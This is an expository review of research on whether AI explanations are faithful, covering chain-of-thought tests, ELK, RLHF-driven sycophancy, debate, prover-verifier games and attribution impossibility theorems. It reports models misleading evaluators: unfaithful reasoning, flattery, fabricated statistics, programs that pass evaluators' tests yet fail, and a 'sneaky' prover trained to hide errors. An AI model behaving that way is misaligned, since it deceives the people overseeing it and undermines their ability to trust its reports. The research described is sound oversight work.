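Lanham and colleagues tested the connection more directly by interfering with the reasoning itself. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and generated 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They then made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
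- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced all the reasoning with dots.
- They had a model reword it.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model then reached 6%, which was not an answer option, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the written reasoning.

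On other questions it mostly wasn't. The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning.

| Questions | Answer changed after a cut | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 26% | 42% | 43% |
| 57 academic and other subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 68% | 71% |
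| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 96% | 96% |

Without its reasoning, the model would nearly always have given the same answers to easy science questions. On the logic problems, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved them.

The other two changes tested for hidden uses of the text. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from the extra computing that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning barely lowered accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. However, these results are for one model from 2023, and Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in their word choice.

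The reasoning may be accurate even if cutting it doesn't change the answer, because the model could be carrying out the same steps internally. If cutting it does change the answer, something the text omits may also have influenced the answer, as the professor's opinion did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know the model's real process.

### When a task needs the writing

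These results suggest that written reasoning is most worth reading when a task needs more calculation than a model can do while producing one piece of text. The model then has to write down intermediate results and use them later.

Lanham and colleagues also tested addition. In one example, a model added 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 in pairs, wrote down 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then gave the total, 492. If the model needed to write those four sums to reach 492, a person who checks them is checking the calculation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its later account of carrying the 1 was not part of the calculation.

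The same reasoning helps explain why models do badly on cue tests. A model can copy a professor's answer without any intermediate steps, so its written reasoning doesn't have to mention the professor. Planning to break into a computer network probably takes many steps, and a model may have to write most of them down. Young reports a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's calculation.

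Models rely less on their written reasoning as they improve. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In the addition tests, models relied on their reasoning less when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model. That is a serious drawback for a hospital or a bank, which would also have to find out which tasks its model could do without written reasoning.

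Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can leave out some of what influenced that answer. For example, a model might need to write a long comparison of two job applicants, but it can give one of them the benefit of the doubt because of his name without writing any extra steps.

### Whether an explanation predicts the model

Other tests evaluate explanations without examining what happened inside the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied simulatability to explanations in words. In the paper's terms, a good explanation should have generality, meaning that a reader can use it to infer what the model would do on other inputs, and precision, meaning that those inferences are right.

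*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to leave, came from real records.

1. The model answers a question about one person and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar record, which differs in at most two facts.
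3. Five other language models predict the first model's answer for that record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers score the predictions.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the score is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

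Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer between 5% and 15% of the time, most often with the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its first explanation had given readers no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

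The model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result suggests that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model, but this doesn't require the model to observe its own calculation. If a model tends to give great weight to a patient's age, and also tends to write about age, its explanations will be informative even if the two habits have no direct connection.

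The predictors in this experiment were language models, but in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations also helped human participants. The explanations made participants less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, so a 10-point gain in one study may not be better than a 5-point gain in another.

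The title of Mayne and colleagues' paper overstates how strongly better predictions support faithfulness, since a model's false claim that it carried the 1 would also help people predict its answers.

### Training models to report on themselves

If a model's explanations are often incomplete or wrong, developers could try to train it to give better ones, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. Many researchers have used planted cues, because they can remove the cue and see whether the answer changes. But a model may learn to report only that sort of cue. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 in a more general setting.

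Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had another model pick out strange responses. An automated investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program that included this function:

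`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, since a "max" of 10 suggests the result never exceeds 10.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the answer, and trained models to answer them about their own responses. The models improved on behaviours not covered in training, on prompts from a different source, and on the older tests with planted cues, which is a much broader improvement than in the earlier results.

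Training models to write full explanations had weaker, mixed results, which is a serious limitation. To ask Gemma whether the names mattered, a user must already suspect the names. She could then simply rename them in her prompt and see whether Gemma's answer changed, since, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone can run such an experiment instead of asking the model about it. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause that she hadn't thought of, but the researchers had no certain way to tell which of those explanations were right. (Some developers have taken a different approach and trained models to write explanations that a second party can check.)

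The same experiments tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could do better. A language model tried to predict the effect of each edit, with or without one of three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide something. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement that the cause led to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had mattered. The predictor was not allowed to intervene in the model, so the result isn't evidence against methods that do, such as Lindsey and colleagues' swap of one addition feature for another.

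Karvonen and colleagues also applied their procedure to reasoning models. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. In some of these cases, the reasoning was unfaithful even though no one had planted a cue.

### What AI researchers expected

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the 912 who answered, 20% thought it more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10% to 40%.

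Another question was whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was "even chance". This question was easier to satisfy than the first, which was about typical systems, so the researchers may not have expected much progress in those 15 years.

Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. The respondents also answered before reasoning models were common. Those models give users far more text about how they reach an answer, but respondents were asked whether users would know the true reasons, and longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. In Young's tests, the model with the longest chains of thought acknowledged the cue only 57% of the time, compared with 85% for one of the models with the shortest.

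## Training AI systems to give explanations people can check, 2016 to 2026

Karvonen and colleagues could train models to answer yes-or-no questions about themselves because their experiments supplied the correct answers. For most explanations nobody has a correct answer to train on, so developers often ask people which of two responses is better and train the model to write more like the preferred one. This method has the weakness Armstrong had found in using approval to judge an AI's summaries, since a convincing false explanation gets as much approval as a true one.

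### Informed oversight

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty for machine learning and called it the informed oversight problem. Someone who rates a system's actions during training has to be able to work out all the information the system uses that bears on how good each action is. Otherwise the system can earn a high rating for an action even though its calculation contains evidence that the action is bad.

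Suppose an AI has to paint original pictures, but copies one from an obscure artist whose work it stored during training. A judge who sees only the painting may rate it highly. Showing her everything the system sees might not be enough either. For example, someone overseeing a program that defends a computer network could watch all the traffic and still miss an attack, because she can't interpret the traffic as well as the program can.

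A person rating an AI system's actions could give a low rating to every action she doesn't understand. But the system would then never learn to take actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The rater could also rate actions by their results, but this fails when the harm is slow to appear or hard to see.

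Christiano also suggested rewarding the system for explaining itself. It would choose an action a and an explanation e to maximise

$$\text{rating}(a, e) + \text{informativeness}(a, e)$$

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating an AI system receives. Suppose a judge gives a copied painting 9 points if she thinks it is original and 2 if she knows its source, and adds a bonus of 3 points for informativeness if the system names the source. The system then scores 5 if it names the source and 9 if it doesn't. Naming the source gives the higher score only if the bonus is more than 7. But with a bonus of 8, the system scores 10 for copying a painting and admitting it, which may be more than it could score with an original painting and little to disclose.

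### A reporter for what the system knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center studied a more precise version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One component, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries it out. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for plans whose footage they will like. It might find a plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, because the footage would look just as good.

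The predictor has to take the swap into account to predict the footage correctly, so the information people need is somewhere in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

The training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

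| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief steals it and tapes a photo of it over the lens, but the tape is visible | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can train a reporter on the first three cases, but the human simulator and the direct translator both get all three right. They would differ on the fourth, but nobody can answer it reliably. If the training data includes such a case anyway, people will label it "safe". The human simulator then scores four out of four and the direct translator three, so training favours the wrong reporter. Adding more easy cases doesn't help, because the two reporters agree on all of them.

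Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a less exotic example. A questioner asks a language model whether training has made it completely honest. The model predicts which answer he is most likely to believe and outputs "yes". He then asks for a superintelligent insight and is delighted with the response, "All problems are caused by your outgroup."

More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend them but don't want to rely on them, since people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it. Another approach is to add a reward that favours the direct translator. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so one proposal gives a higher reward to reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize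 results* describe how a human simulator could still earn this reward. If a person who saw the footage would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe, the reporter can treat the predictor's state as a random number and answer "stolen" in 5% of such cases. This variation earns the reward but has nothing to do with where the diamond is.

These counterexamples don't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. The table does show that a perfect score on questions people can check is no evidence for one reporter over the other.

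Evans and colleagues describe a different failure, which they call "strategic delusion". If developers require a system to say only what it believes, but reward it for a false statement, training may lead it to believe that statement. This is less likely in the vault example, because developers train the predictor to match the footage. A predictor with false beliefs about thieves would often predict the footage incorrectly.

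### Approval and wrong answers

Developers usually train language models on approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

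This can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 55% of the time. A standard reward model gives the flattering answer a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by

$$e^{0.2/\beta}$$

A model that used to give the two answers equally often will then give the flattering one about 88% of the time if β is 0.1, and about 98% if β is 0.05. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data make a model more flattering, and recommends using them to audit reward models.

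According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

OpenAI could fix the flattery because users noticed it, but wrong answers that people can't recognise are a harder problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such answers more common. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science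 or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare language models on that website.

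| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were rarely more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change in correctness for the second row at −1.8 points. After RLHF, the evaluators in the first row misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

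Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's pre-RLHF program for the same task passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and the evaluator found the mistake.

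Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators spent at least as long on outputs from after RLHF as on those from before it, and most individual evaluators made more errors on the later outputs. When the researchers used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

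The time limit probably explains much of the evaluators' difficulty. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people need around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had only three. But Wen and colleagues point out that people who supply ratings for training often spend only about a minute on each. A bigger limitation is that both models had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Lanham and colleagues' 175 billion. The program result is also less direct evidence about approval, because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model and instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward did, though, match the students' judgements almost as well as the students' judgements matched each other.

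Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs written by the model trained with RLHF. Nobody had deliberately trained this model to mislead people, so its wrong programs may not have had the internal signs that the method detects.

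*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of tests about marketplaces, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering". Paltering means misleading people with true statements, as Martens and colleagues' lender did, so a fact-checker who looks only for false sentences would miss it.

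### Two systems and a judge

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators heard only one side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in 2018 that a second system should argue the other side. Training by debate works roughly like this:

1. Two AI systems receive a question and argue for different answers.
2. Each can point out mistakes in the other's argument.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides which answer is right.
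4. Training rewards the system that persuaded the judge.

The system is still rewarded for winning the judge's approval, but an opponent can now earn that reward by exposing the system's false claims.

Deep Blue's pawn move illustrates how debate could make a huge calculation checkable. One debater claims that the move leads to a good position whatever the opponent does, and the other disagrees. The critic has to name the reply that refutes the move, the defender names the best answer to that reply, and so on. After six moves, the judge has one sequence to read instead of 729 million, and one final position to evaluate. A defender who is right and chooses well will reach a good position whatever the critic replies, while a critic who is right can choose replies that lead to a bad one.

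The debate method needs debaters who can find the decisive argument, a judge who can evaluate the final claim, and a dispute that breaks down into smaller ones. A disagreement about whether a reform made a country better off, for example, may have no final claim that settles it.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early experiments with debate, which had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Radhakrishnan (2023) trained AI models as both debaters and judges, and the debaters became more convincing and the judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues (2024) rewarded models only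 for being persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, and their debates still helped non-expert judges, both human and AI.

Khan and colleagues' result is the most encouraging, because it suggests that training for persuasion can help a judge who hears both sides. Wen and colleagues used the same collection of passages and found that training for approval misled people who heard one side. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that having an opponent caused the different results.

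Most of these debates were also about stories, and the debaters supported their answers with quotations the judge could trust to be genuine. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the debaters' advantage was information the judge lacked. A judge who learns a missing fact from a quotation can often work out the rest herself, but if a proof or design is too difficult for her, quoting more of it may not help.

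### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues worked with school maths problems, where the reader has the whole problem and only needs to follow the reasoning. When they trained a model at OpenAI only to get the right answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate.

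To prevent this, the researchers trained a strong model, the "prover", to write solutions that a much smaller model, the "verifier", could check. Ideally, the prover's solutions should be correct and the verifier should accept them, and the verifier should reject any wrong solution that a similar prover could write. The training repeats four steps:

1. A new verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
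2. The prover receives new problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
4. The researchers add the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data.

The reward compares each solution's score with the average for that problem. If four solutions score 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2.

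| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a point for the correct solution in the third row because the verifier scored it as unconvincing, so it has to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. This was probably because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, and the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

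Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, giving a cost of $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only three gallons, at $75 each. The rest of the solution is consistent, and a hurried reader could easily miss the division error.

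The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people became better and faster at judging them. This evidence comes from almost 16,000 judgements by 75 people. By the end of training, people could check the solutions about as well as they could before training, and many more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

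Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because the researchers never trained the prover on human judgements. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to RLHF, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The finding about people comes from a pilot study with ten participants, which the researchers consider potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month.

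In the same pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. The procedure therefore also produces a system better at deceiving people, which a developer would have to withhold from users. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to train other models to find errors.

The verifier's size also matters. Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train them. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. These limits may not be fixed, because the researchers had not tuned the training for each size.

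The method also needs problems with known answers, since the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. This requirement is easy to meet for school maths, but it rules out problems for which people can't supply the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable solutions in other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems.

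A solution that anyone can check justifies the answer but may not explain how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that when the stakes are high, correctness matters more than understanding. They suggest that one model could reason in whatever way is most accurate while a second turned the result into a readable proof, which might reduce the legibility tax. Wick and Thompson's REX divided the work similarly. A readable proof is enough for a maths problem, but someone who was refused a loan and suspects discrimination would still need to know how the first model reached its decision.

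## What can be proved about an explanation, and what the law requires

Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could check one model's solutions to one set of problems, and the results might differ for another model. A mathematical proof can cover every model of a given kind, including ones nobody has built. Researchers have proved that readers can't learn what they expect to from some explanations, and have proved guarantees about others. Laws can also apply across models, since a bank has to explain a refusal whatever model it uses.

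### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the broadest claim. He argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system have no explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He also argues that for some decisions, no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He exempts simple programs with restricted tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe.

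His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight is just a copy of the model. One that names the two most important facts is easy to read, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy then treats explanation as a form of compression. An explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. If the model and its data are a string of bits (0s and 1s), the explanation is a shorter string from which someone could recover the original. No method can do this for every string, because there are too few shorter strings to give each original its own.

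Take strings of 100 bits, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰. Shortening one by more than 10 bits means replacing it with a string of at most 89 bits, and the number of those is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{89} = 2^{90} - 1$$

There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ strings shorter than 90 bits, and each can stand for only one 100-bit string. A method can therefore shorten fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the 2¹⁰⁰ 100-bit strings by 11 bits or more. The same limit holds for longer strings.

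### What survives of it

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to arbitrary strings, and a trained model is not one. Random sequences of letters are almost never English, yet computers routinely compress English text because it is full of patterns.

The same is true of decisions. Suppose a lender's program uses 30 yes-or-no facts. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible applicants, so a complete list of its decisions takes 1.07 billion bits. Almost no list of that length has a much shorter description. But if the program is a network with 941 weights of 32 bits each, about 30,000 bits (plus a short description of the network's layout) determine the whole list. Yampolskiy could reply that he is asking whether anyone can compress the network itself. Counting strings can't answer that question, because the answer depends on what trained networks are like.

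Compression is also a poor measure of whether people can understand something. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but people can't read it. And a random string of eight bits is easy to take in at a glance, even though it usually can't be shortened.

A more basic problem is that Yampolskiy counts an explanation as inaccurate if it omits anything relevant. "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true even though nobody could reconstruct the network from it. An omission can mislead a reader, but it is a different fault from a false statement. People who ask for an explanation also rarely want a complete one.

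Yampolskiy also argues that some decisions have no explanation because, by Gödel's theorem, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. He describes the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it is correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But such a proof justifies the decision, whereas an explanation has to show why the program produced its output. Since the program reached that output in a finite number of steps, a record of those steps can always exist. The record may be far too long to read, as Deep Blue's would be, but Gödel's theorem is not the reason.

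No method can give a short and complete account of every possible system. If a decision depends on thousands of small factors, none of them negligible, any short account has to omit some, and someone has to choose which. This argument doesn't show how many real decisions are like this.

Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He advises against it because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. People can still choose to accept that loss, as they can with Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax.

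### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a narrower result that matters more in practice. It covers every feature attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
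- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from such a share about how changing the input would change the output.

Suppose two lenders each use a model with one input, income. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is a person who earns £50,000.

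| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 5 | 5 |
| £31,000 | 6 | 4 |
| £32,000 | 7 | 3 |
| £50,000 (the baseline) | 3 | 3 |

When a model has only one input, completeness determines that input's share, so income gets 5 − 3 = +2 under both models. But an extra £1,000 of income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

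Someone who sees only "+2" has to give the same answer for both models. If she answers "a higher income would help" with probability p, she is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1, just as they would if she had tossed a coin. The theorem extends this to any way of reading the share:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the reader's lowest success rate across all models with one kind of behaviour, and specificity is her lowest success rate across all models with the other kind.

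The proof constructs such pairs. For any behaviour near the applicant's case and any share, there is a model with both. The model's output can vary as needed between the applicant and the baseline, which changes the share without affecting the model's behaviour near her. This requires a baseline that includes cases outside her immediate neighbourhood and a type of model flexible enough to vary in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

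Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions: deciding whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result, and checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that values close to zero don't guarantee this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

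The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, the sign of the share gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time, which is a high error rate but still better than chance. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but were about as bad as the others on images.

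The theorem leaves simpler methods open. A gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in an input. For larger changes, the user can run the model again with different values. Suppose an input can vary by 0.05, the output never changes faster than the input, and she wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01. By the paper's formula, the probability that n random trials detect it is

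$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five trials are enough for 92%, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows very quickly if the inputs have to vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs. But an applicant who wants to know whether another £1,000 would help needs only one trial, if the bank will run it for her.

According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. For example, if years in a job and years at an address nearly always rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies on years in the job, and another an equally accurate model that relies on years at the address. A ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about at least one of the models, or leave the two inputs unranked.

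### Inputs that guarantee the output

Other researchers have designed explanations that come with a proof. A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs that fixes the output: as long as they keep their values, no permitted change to the other inputs can alter the model's decision. If S is the set, x the case, and B the permitted variations of x, the requirement is

$$\text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B: \quad f(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

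where the inputs in S come from x and all the others from x̃.

The full set of inputs is always a sufficient explanation, so researchers look for smaller sets. Suppose an alarm sounds if it detects smoke, or if it detects both heat and carbon monoxide, and it has just detected all three. Smoke alone is a sufficient explanation, and so are heat and carbon monoxide together. The second set is minimal, because neither reading is enough without the other, but it isn't the smallest.

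The standard procedure starts with every input and tests them one at a time, removing an input if the remaining ones are still sufficient. If it tests smoke first, it ends with heat and carbon monoxide, but if it tests heat first, it ends with smoke alone. It also can't test removals separately and then combine them, because either smoke or heat can be removed on its own, but removing both leaves only carbon monoxide, which isn't enough to sound the alarm.

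Each of these checks takes a lot of computing time for a neural network, and the procedure needs one for every input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that the checking problem is NP-complete, which means that with every known method, computing time can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) places it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be beyond NP. The same paper notes that the smallest set is much easier to find for models that add up a separate small network for each input, which is another point in favour of Rudin's interpretable models.

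Bassan and colleagues save time by working with a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and have the reduced network output a range that always contains the original's output. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. If the check for sufficiency fails on the reduced network, they split some of the merged units and try again. This cut the average time to explain the result for a traffic sign picture from about six and a half hours to just under three. A handwritten digit took two minutes.

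They also checked explanations from Anchors, the method that picks out a few features which nearly always produce the same output. Those features were sufficient to guarantee the output for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of a set of small photographs. Anchors isn't designed to provide guarantees, so these results don't mean it malfunctioned, but a user who reads its rule as a guarantee would usually be wrong.

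Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) sped this up further in *FAME* by calculating limits on how much a group of pixels could together affect the output, which let them remove many pixels at once. The table compares their method with VERIX+, the best earlier one.

| Images and type of network | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 225 pixels, 9 seconds |
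| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 122 pixels, 6 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 5 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 7 seconds |

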